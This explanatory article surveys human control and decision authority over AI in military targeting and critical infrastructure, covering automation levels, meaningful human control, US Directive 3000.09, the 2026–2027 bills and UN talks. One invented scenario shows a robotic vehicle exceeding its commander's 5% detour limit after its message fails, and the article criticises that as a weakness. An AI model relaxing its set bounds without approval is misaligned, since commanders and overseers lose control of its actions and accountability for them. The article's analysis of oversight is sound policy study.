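# Human control and decision authority over AI in defence and critical infrastructure

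## What does it mean for a person to hold decision authority over an AI system?

Decision authority is the recognised right and duty of a named person or role to make a decision and answer for it. For example, a commander may hold it over the firing of a missile, and a control-room operator may hold it over the switching of a power line. Armed forces and the operators of power, water, nuclear and transport systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort information, recommend actions and in some cases carry them out. Human control over AI is broader than decision authority and includes the design choices, rules, training and working practices that let people exercise their authority when an AI system does part of the work.

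Knowing who presses the button is not enough to establish who holds decision authority, as two imagined cases show. In the first, an air-defence officer watches a radar display on which software has labelled an approaching aircraft "probably hostile". The officer has less than a minute to decide whether to fire. In the second, an operator in a grid control room sees that a power line is close to overload. Software recommends opening one breaker and closing another to reroute the current, and the operator can do both with one click.

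Formally, the officer and the grid operator make the decisions. Each uses an AI decision-support system, which gathers information, analyses it or recommends an action, while a person decides whether to act. But an officer who cannot see why the software chose the label can only follow it or guess. A grid operator who has ten minutes and a network model can test the switching before deciding. With only thirty seconds and no model, the operator is hardly better off than the officer.

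### Four stages, and how far each is automated

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan, provides a standard way to analyse how people and automated systems share a decision. It divides the decision into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so saying only that a system "is automated" or "has a human in charge" leaves out the important details of which stages are automated and how far.

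In the air-defence case, machines do nearly all the gathering and analysis, and the officer selects the action. The grid software also proposes the action. The officer therefore handles more of the stages of the decision than the grid operator does, but this can overstate the officer's control, because a label such as "probably hostile" comes close to settling what to do next. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system which only assembles a picture of the situation, without recommending anything, still influences the decisions people base on it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, reports that early AI tools for military intelligence and surveillance narrowed the options people perceived before any human review began.

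Engineers still borrow from a ten-level scale to describe the degree of automation. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the scale. At level 1 the person does everything until handing the job to the computer to implement. At level 3 the computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow. At level 5 it selects an action and implements it if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. At level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell the person.

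The step from level 5 to level 6 corresponds to the distinction most policy documents make between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a broken radio link, the action goes ahead only in the second case. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). Some writers add further positions, such as "over the loop", which *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, uses for an operator who has strategic oversight but lacks detailed control, and who may have too little information to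 know when to step in.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Legal definitions differ in detail. A person may still be on the loop of such a weapon, but Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US military policy does not require a human in the loop.

Tsamados and colleagues note that no proper guidance exists for fitting the ten levels to a particular setting, and that other researchers have criticised the scale for having little empirical support and ignoring moral responsibility. The scale also leaves out the conditions in which the person works, so level 5 covers both an officer who has four seconds to approve a shot and a planner who has an afternoon to approve a maintenance schedule.

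### Control before operation and control during it

People can exercise control over an AI system both before and during its operation. Control before operation covers designing the system, setting its operating bounds (the limits of place, time, target or equipment type, and conditions within which it may be used) and deciding whether to put it into service. It can include pre-authorisation, which is human approval given in advance for a class of actions within those bounds. Control during operation covers approving single actions, supervising the system and stopping it.

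Sheridan's account of a supervisor's job, as summarised by Tsamados and colleagues, has five steps: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from experience. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the machine is running. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight after deployment into real-time oversight, which corrects or halts a single output, and systemic oversight, which looks at many outputs over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. In the grid case, the operator who rejects one switching plan is exercising real-time oversight. An engineer who notices that a month of recommendations has relied on the same ageing transformer, and has the authority to get the software changed, is exercising systemic oversight.

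According to Annett and Giordano, as autonomy rises, authority moves to earlier decisions about design, authorisation and policy. They think the drawback is that deliberation no longer happens at the moment of action. Whether earlier decisions can provide enough human control is one of the oldest disputes in the field. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the two sides at the time among lawyers and ethicists. Roorda held that NATO's existing targeting procedures, which include planning and the choice of means, can preserve human control over an autonomous weapon. O'Connell and Asaro held that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, has since argued that armed forces may permissibly use some weapons that select and engage targets with no human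 input or oversight at the time, which O'Connell and Asaro's requirement would rule out.

Schraagen (2024) gives one reason to take advance control seriously. Schraagen argues that machines only ever have bounded autonomy, by analogy with the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", and that these bounds make human control over military systems possible. The argument works only as far as the bounds hold. Planners can write them only for conditions they foresee, and Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the relevant conditions in a complex environment, which has many unknowns and keeps changing. They add that surprises are less likely in simpler settings. Advance control should therefore count for more in a substation with known equipment than over a contested coastline.

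A research group of NATO's Science and Technology Organization concluded in January 2026 that human control needs attention throughout a system's lifecycle, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group listed 17 approaches, from technical design to training.

### What a person needs for the authority to be real

To hold decision authority during operation, a person needs information, time, competence and the power to intervene. Someone who lacks any one of these may be the decision-maker in name only. Hepworth and colleagues find similar requirements in existing definitions of human control: operators with enough training and clear information, a working way to intervene and enough time to use it, a system that behaves predictably, and a framework of accountability from design to decommissioning.

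The air-defence officer needs information about what the label is based on and how certain the classification is, and preferably a source independent of that software. The officer also needs enough time to understand the information as well as react to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of a person with neither the information nor the time, whose whole job is to press a button by reflex whenever a lamp lights up. Competence includes knowing the system's weaknesses, and it declines without practice. Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which operators who seldom engage with a task lose their skill and their sensitivity to warning signs, then handle the next failure worse, after which managers may conclude that more automation is needed.

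Gaube and colleagues hold that to have the power to intervene, an overseer must understand when action is called for and have enough causal influence to bring it about. An operator whose stop button takes effect only after the missile has left lacks that influence. Even a button that works immediately is not enough if the operator cannot tell a fault from normal behaviour. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This is worse for the officer or operator than having no role, because they will be blamed for a bad outcome.

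Even a person who has all four can rely on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. The officer who fires on an airliner because of the label makes the first mistake, and the grid operator who overlooks an overheating line because no alarm sounded makes the second. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Designers need to consider both bias and aversion, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, repeated warnings that the software makes mistakes may lead an operator to reject good advice along with bad. Hepworth and colleagues observe that operators who trust a system too little forgo its benefits and often add to their own workload.

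### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became the usual name for the standard that the humans involved must have real influence over an outcome, and the knowledge and time to exercise it. The British organisation Article 36 put the phrase at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons, and many governments and scholars adopted it before anyone had worked out what it required of engineers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory. They took John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of when people are responsible for their own actions and extended it to actions that people carry out through machines. The resulting theory sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

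Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. "System" here includes the operators, interfaces and procedures as well as the software. The condition is modelled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change when the facts changed. For example, a commander's method for finding out whether children are near a target would have to report them if they were present and report none if they were not. The system's behaviour must also change when what the commander has reason to do changes. Since machine learning gives probabilities and not certainties, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a threshold of reliability suited to the purpose.

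An image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. But most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the software had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Software that labels aircraft could fail in the same way. If it had learned to treat aircraft off the published routes as hostile, it would do well in exercises and then mislabel an airliner that had turned to avoid a storm. Having an officer in the loop would not fix this unless the officer could see what the label was based on.

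Tracking has some consequences that people who equate control with an approval button may find odd. The reasons need not be the operator's; they can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* <br>

explains, the theory rests control mainly on how closely a machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, where classical engineering, as the same work describes it, looks to the causal link between controller and machine. A system can also be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends, if its controllers' ends are bad. And since someone has to judge which reasons are relevant, two honest inspectors can disagree about whether a given system passes.

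Tracing requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. The idea is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to pilots who fly with automatic collision avoidance. A pilot ought to check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, and one who skips the check may be responsible for being unable to take that action later. If the pilot did check but the designers had hidden or misunderstood a flaw, responsibility shifts to the designers.

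The tracing condition requires more than naming a responsible person. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. He argues that identifying the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible party would not satisfy the condition unless that person had suitable training and the technology made it feasible to act on the responsibility.

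Kozlovski also finds a gap in the theory, because tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one action, and sometimes they do not. The grid operator may have to choose between cutting power to a factory for an hour and running a transformer hot, with no common measure for ranking the two. Software that shows a single recommendation in such a case makes a choice that the reasons do not settle, and the operator may never learn that there was a choice to make. This seems a serious objection for decision-support systems in particular, since they usually output a ranked list or a single best option.

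### The proposal to speak of command

Hepworth and colleagues, who work on military robotics in Australia, want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They model this on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the method. A machine would receive its task in the same way and act by itself within the commander's intent. The term comes from an earlier paper by Kate Devitt (2023), who compared advance instructions to a weapon with the directives that patients write about their future medical care.

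They argue that constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam or exploit, and that it gives up the speed for which armed forces buy autonomous systems. They also argue that a standard built around one operator's ability to override one machine fits poorly with how armies work, because armies already assign responsibility through command.

In an invented mission used as an illustration, a robotic vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. When dust forces the vehicle to slow down, adding 2–3% to the journey time, it carries on and informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that does not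 get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is partway along it.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command working as it would among people. But it is the weak point of their proposal, because they describe the 5% as a limit on what the vehicle may do, and a limit that a machine can relax when the radio fails is closer to a reporting rule than to an operating bound. A lieutenant who did the same could explain the judgement afterwards and face discipline for it. Since the vehicle can do neither, the commander or those who certified the vehicle months before must answer for it, and tracing depends on whether any of them understood that it would behave this way.

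Replacing meaningful human control with command changes less than the new name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight and intervention by a human operator, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required that. A vehicle that reliably followed a distant commander's reasons could meet their tracking condition. Command adds a familiar military form for stating those reasons in advance. It depends on the machine interpreting the commander's intent correctly. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand robots, but nobody has yet defined, formalised or measured the machine's side of a shared understanding.

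## What must humans decide under the rules for military AI?

The law of armed conflict has no article on AI, but it binds any armed force that uses AI in an attack. It places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. National policies, above all US Directive 3000.09, add rules on how weapons must work and who must approve them before they enter service. None of these rules requires a person to approve every shot.

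### What the law requires of the person who decides on an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution as law. Distinction means that forces may attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to assume that they are. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". On precaution, Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, give warning where circumstances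 permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Suppose software gives a planner a list of buildings, one of them marked as an enemy command post with 87% confidence. The figure is evidence on distinction, meaning whether the building is a military target, but the planner must still do what is feasible to check it, such as looking at recent imagery from another source. The figure has no bearing on proportionality. To judge that, the planner must estimate who else is in the building and weigh their lives against what the attack would achieve, which depends on the commander's plan.

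"Feasible" makes the duty depend on circumstances, including the time available. This weakens the duty when an armed force buys software that produces targets faster than its staff can check them, because less checking is then feasible for each target. It would be odd if the force could excuse limited checking by citing a shortage of time it had created, but the protocol does not address this directly.

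The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that these duties fall on people, and that a weapon need not make legal judgements. On that reading, a commander can comply by judging beforehand that a weapon released in a certain area for a certain time will strike only lawful targets. The judgement becomes less reliable as the area and time grow, because civilians can enter after the commander last looked. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed requiring human supervision and limiting targets, duration and area.

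Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine, before any attack, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether by its nature it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. For a weapon with AI, the answer to the last question depends on test results, such as how often the software mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher and in what terrain. A review covers the weapon in its expected use and does not approve any particular attack. It can go out of date when the supplier updates the software.

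### How Directive 3000.09 works

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapon systems include operator-supervised ones, which have a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that an operator fires at a particular ship is semi-autonomous, even if it guides itself to the ship.

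The central requirement, which covers both categories, is that a weapon's design must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on US defence legislation, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive as requiring broader human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" forces use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A person may therefore assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A human in the loop is one way to comply, and pre-authorisation within operating bounds is another.

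The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. The department must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review for an urgent military need.

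Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, if their targets are equipment such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment

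The air-defence officer who has less than a minute to act on a "probably hostile" label would have little involvement in this review process. As long as the officer selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from review. If a ship's crew switches to an automatic mode against incoming missiles, the weapon becomes autonomous but is still exempt because it is defending the ship. The review mainly covers weapons that go out and search for targets.

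Much depends on the word "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. US diplomats have defended it as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgement differs between a missile interceptor and a loitering drone. This is a fair point about weapons in general, but it leaves the reviewing officials to decide what is appropriate for each weapon, usually out of public view. Congress has responded by requiring the disclosure of more information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver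 within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration.

### The presidential order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) says it directs the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its provisions on human authority gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and require the secretary to review it every year after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A separate instruction gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise procurement so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors.

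The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No reissued directive seems to have been publicly reported by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest known. The department may have finished a revision without announcing it, and because it must brief the defence committees, they could learn of one well before the public does.

Respect for the chain of command is a different standard from human judgement over force. A weapon could follow every order from its legitimate commander and still leave that commander with too little information to judge an attack. Which standard the revised directive puts first matters a great deal, particularly because the department's contract policy of "any lawful use" leaves the law and its own directives as the main limits on how it uses a supplier's model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo gives some indication of the department's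 priorities. It contains the line "speed wins" and, as Basumallik and colleagues quote it, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

### The defence authorisation bill for 2027

Congress can set limits in statute that a defense secretary cannot rewrite, usually through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets both chambers' versions of the 2027 bill as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

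The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June and approved it by 18 votes to 9, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The department would also have to design and use the systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" when they use force. The first phrase would write the directive's standard into law. The text also specifies features that the directive leaves vaguer: supervision by operators, ways to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also make the directive's review process law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

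The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the wording follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, had added a provision to the defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Kelly calls this idea "ultimate human responsibility". He had set it out in a stand-alone U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and the committee adopted substantial parts of that bill. The stand-alone bill defines the phrase as "the ability of a human commander or operator to exercise informed human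 agency". The commander or operator must be able to understand the weapon's operational context, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", and to ensure compliance with the law.

This is closer to a working standard than anything in the directive. It connects authority with understanding, and the bill backs it with duties that someone could inspect:

- Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets and assessing threats manually, so that they could carry on if the system failed.
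- They could report doubts about a weapon or its interface without fear of reprisal.
- A central repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would collect failures and near misses, including cases in which AI picked a target against the commander's intent but nobody fired.
- Before the department fielded a weapon able to select and engage targets without human supervision, the director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify it, after an independent team had tried to jam, spoof and manipulate it.

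However, Kelly's bill requires designs to allow supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", and the whole list of design duties applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer that builds a drone without a radio link could argue that supervision is not appropriate given the drone's design. The drone would still need certification, so the test director would have to decide whether to accept that argument. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the director's office by two-thirds.

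The House took a lighter approach. Basumallik and colleagues report that its version gives the department a year to update its policy, which must "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force". The policy must include procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating that use of force, but the House wording specifies much less than the Senate committee's about what those people must know or be able to do. The Senate version does not address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the review aside. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress chooses detailed rules, it could let them expire after one or two years so that it has to revisit them.

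None of this wording had become law by 8 December 2026. The committee reported its bill, S. 4784, to the Senate on 15 June. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a vote to take it up failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and that a new motion followed on 27 July. In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing a bill passed by the full House with one approved only by the Senate committee. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and did not yet have a bill number. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. The phrases quoted above come from the earlier versions, and Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that the final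 provision on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both.

### The gap for decision-support systems

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore does not cover software that reads drone video, ranks buildings and proposes a strike list to a planning staff, even if the software proposes a hundred targets a day, as long as it does not control the weapon. The directive's design rules do apply to an interceptor that shoots down rockets.

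Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compare the two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). Both raise similar questions about human judgement in targeting. Yet governments have spent more than a decade negotiating over autonomous weapons and have given decision-support systems much less attention. The usual justification is that a person using a decision-support system still makes the decision. This is sound if the person has the time and information to disagree with the software. Otherwise, the only difference between the two kinds of system is that a person clicks to approve what the software recommends.

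The definition of an autonomous weapon affects how wide the gap is. One 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets by themselves. Another bill in Congress covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the "or", a weapon that only identifies targets would count as autonomous even if a person fired every shot, so the rules would cover some targeting aids. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. But no definition of a weapon will cover software that runs on a laptop in a planning cell and sends its output to people by message.

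The duty to review weapons under Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare, and lawyers disagree about whether an analytical tool counts as either. The lawyer Klaudia Klonowska has argued that the duty can extend to decision-support systems. A state that takes the narrower view may use such a tool without an Article 36 review.

Some US rules do cover these systems. Kelly's bill applies its main requirement to any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as to autonomous weapons, though its certification duty covers only weapons that operate without supervision. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes sections headed "Derived sourcing requirements for artificial intelligence outputs" and "Assessment of artificial intelligence effects on warfighter skill retention and operational readiness". Both topics matter more for analysts who use AI outputs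 than for autonomous weapons.

The defence act for 2026, which is in force, goes further in one respect. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it requires a team of Pentagon technology officials to create a common framework for assessing AI models, grade the models by the risk of their use case, and set up a process for approving use cases. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A targeting tool that serves one headquarters could have fewer users than that, and it is unclear how the framework would apply to it.

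There are reasons to leave part of the gap open. If every program that sorts intelligence needed approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials, those officials would have time for little else, and units would wait months for software that may help them avoid mistakes. A lighter review, limited to tools that nominate or rank targets, would be easier to defend. Reviewers could check whether users can see the evidence behind a recommendation and how long they typically have to assess it.

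### Commitments by the United States, Britain and NATO

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023, covers all military AI, including decision support. More than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree to give each military AI capability explicit, well-defined uses, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and to train the people who use or approve these systems so that they understand the systems' limits and the risk of automation bias is reduced. They also agree to build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and sets up no body to check compliance.

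British policy, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government rejects weapons that would operate without it, but does not require a person to approve each engagement. The policy's ethical principles cover defence AI generally, including decision support. NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, also apply to AI in general. One requires clear human responsibility, and another requires that users can detect unintended consequences and disengage the system. Each member state has to turn these principles into its own procurement rules and training.

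### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules. According to a report from The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

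Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan are among the states that want a treaty, and campaigners count more than 120 states in favour. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross have also called for one. Supporters argue that existing law is unclear about how much human judgement an attack needs, and that a government can withdraw a national policy whenever it likes. Directive 3000.09 lends some weight to the second argument, since one presidential memorandum was enough to order its revision.

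The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat, and American officials have preferred shared good practice, which states can adapt as the technology changes. Russia has long argued that the law of armed conflict already suffices. China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal defined these so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. It required, among other features, that a weapon be lethal and impossible to stop once started.

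In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 abstaining. The resolution arranged further consultations, so the vote does not show that 166 states would sign a treaty. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block or weaken a binding text.

Even a treaty might not cover planning software. The experts' 2025 working draft described an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. An officer who approves a strike from a software-generated list is intervening, so the software would fall outside that description. In December 2024, the General Assembly opened a separate discussion of AI in the military domain, which is broad enough to include decision support but has no mandate to write rules.

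## Which decisions may AI take in power, nuclear, water and transport systems?

Many countries had rules on who may operate a reactor, direct a transmission grid or command an aircraft long before AI, and those rules still apply when software does part of the work. The main ones do not ban AI from operating decisions outright, but they hold licensed or certified people, and the companies that employ them, responsible for those decisions. Most of the AI that operators have publicly described in recent years reads data or makes recommendations. The systems that act by themselves handle narrow tasks, such as dosing chemicals and timing traffic lights.

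### What AI does in these sectors

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue model, which runs from sensors and valves at level 0 to a company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance led by the US cyber agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, places predictive machine learning mainly at levels 0 to 3. Some local controllers run small models that spot anomalies or balance loads, and models one level higher warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

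Forecasting is a well-established use of AI. Britain's National Energy System Operator has used solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix, whose models read satellite images to predict output over the next few hours. Control-room staff use the forecast when deciding how much reserve generation to hold. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, the owner, PG&E, introduced a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon that searches the plant's technical documents but does not operate equipment. In 2025, California's grid operator prepared to pilot Genie, a tool from the software company OATI, for outage planning, starting with reading maintenance reports that engineers had been searching by hand.

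Other systems recommend actions. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, developed a tool called GridOptions that proposes switching actions to relieve congestion expected the next day. Google's Green Light project suggests changes to traffic-signal timing, and city engineers decide whether to make them.

A few systems act without waiting for a person. South Korea's state water company, K-water, uses AI to set chemical doses at its Hwaseong treatment plant. In Pittsburgh, software called Surtrac, which the city began using in 2012, adjusts signals at individual junctions as traffic arrives. Both work in a closed loop, meaning that the software measures the result of its action and adjusts accordingly. Errors in both settings are also fairly easy to correct or contain. Sensors later in the treatment process can detect a wrong dose, often before the water leaves the plant, and separate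 signal hardware prevents conflicting green lights. A wrong switching order on a heavily loaded power grid is harder to correct.

AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools, have made less progress. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, lists tasks that have never been automated, such as deciding which optimisation problem to solve, finding out why a plan is infeasible and turning a solution into a safe sequence of switching orders. Agents that could do these tasks are still rare in energy, and the few prototypes act on a simulator. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) covers research systems including GAIA, which supports dispatch and planning for a restart after a blackout, and DrAgent, which analyses disturbance records. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*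 (2026) proposes that agents run the chain of calculations in a grid study while experts validate the work in critical contexts. This would greatly change the work of planning engineers but would not let the agents operate breakers.

### Who already holds authority

US nuclear law is the most explicit. Under 10 CFR 50.54, a federal regulation that sets conditions on reactor licences, the plant's owner may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees. "Controls" means apparatus that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. A licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Anyone operating other equipment that may affect reactivity or power needs that operator's knowledge and consent.

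An AI system cannot hold an operator's licence, but this does not rule out automatic control. Reactors already have systems that shut them down automatically, and some also move control rods automatically to hold a set temperature. Regulators accept these systems as part of the plant's design, and the operator remains responsible for running the plant. Regulators could in principle accept an AI controller in the same way, but its developer would have to show how it behaves across the plant's operating range, which is much harder for a learned model than for a fixed rule. Section 50.54 does not prevent operators from using software that only advises them.

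If a grid company's AI sent a signal that lowered a nuclear plant's turbine output, the reactor's power would also change. The consent rule would apply even though the AI had not touched the controls, so the plant could not let the signal take effect automatically without its operator's knowledge. In an emergency, the regulation allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions if public safety requires it immediately, but a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. AI could propose the departure but not authorise it. These rules could change, because a presidential order of May 2025 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations as a whole within 18 months.

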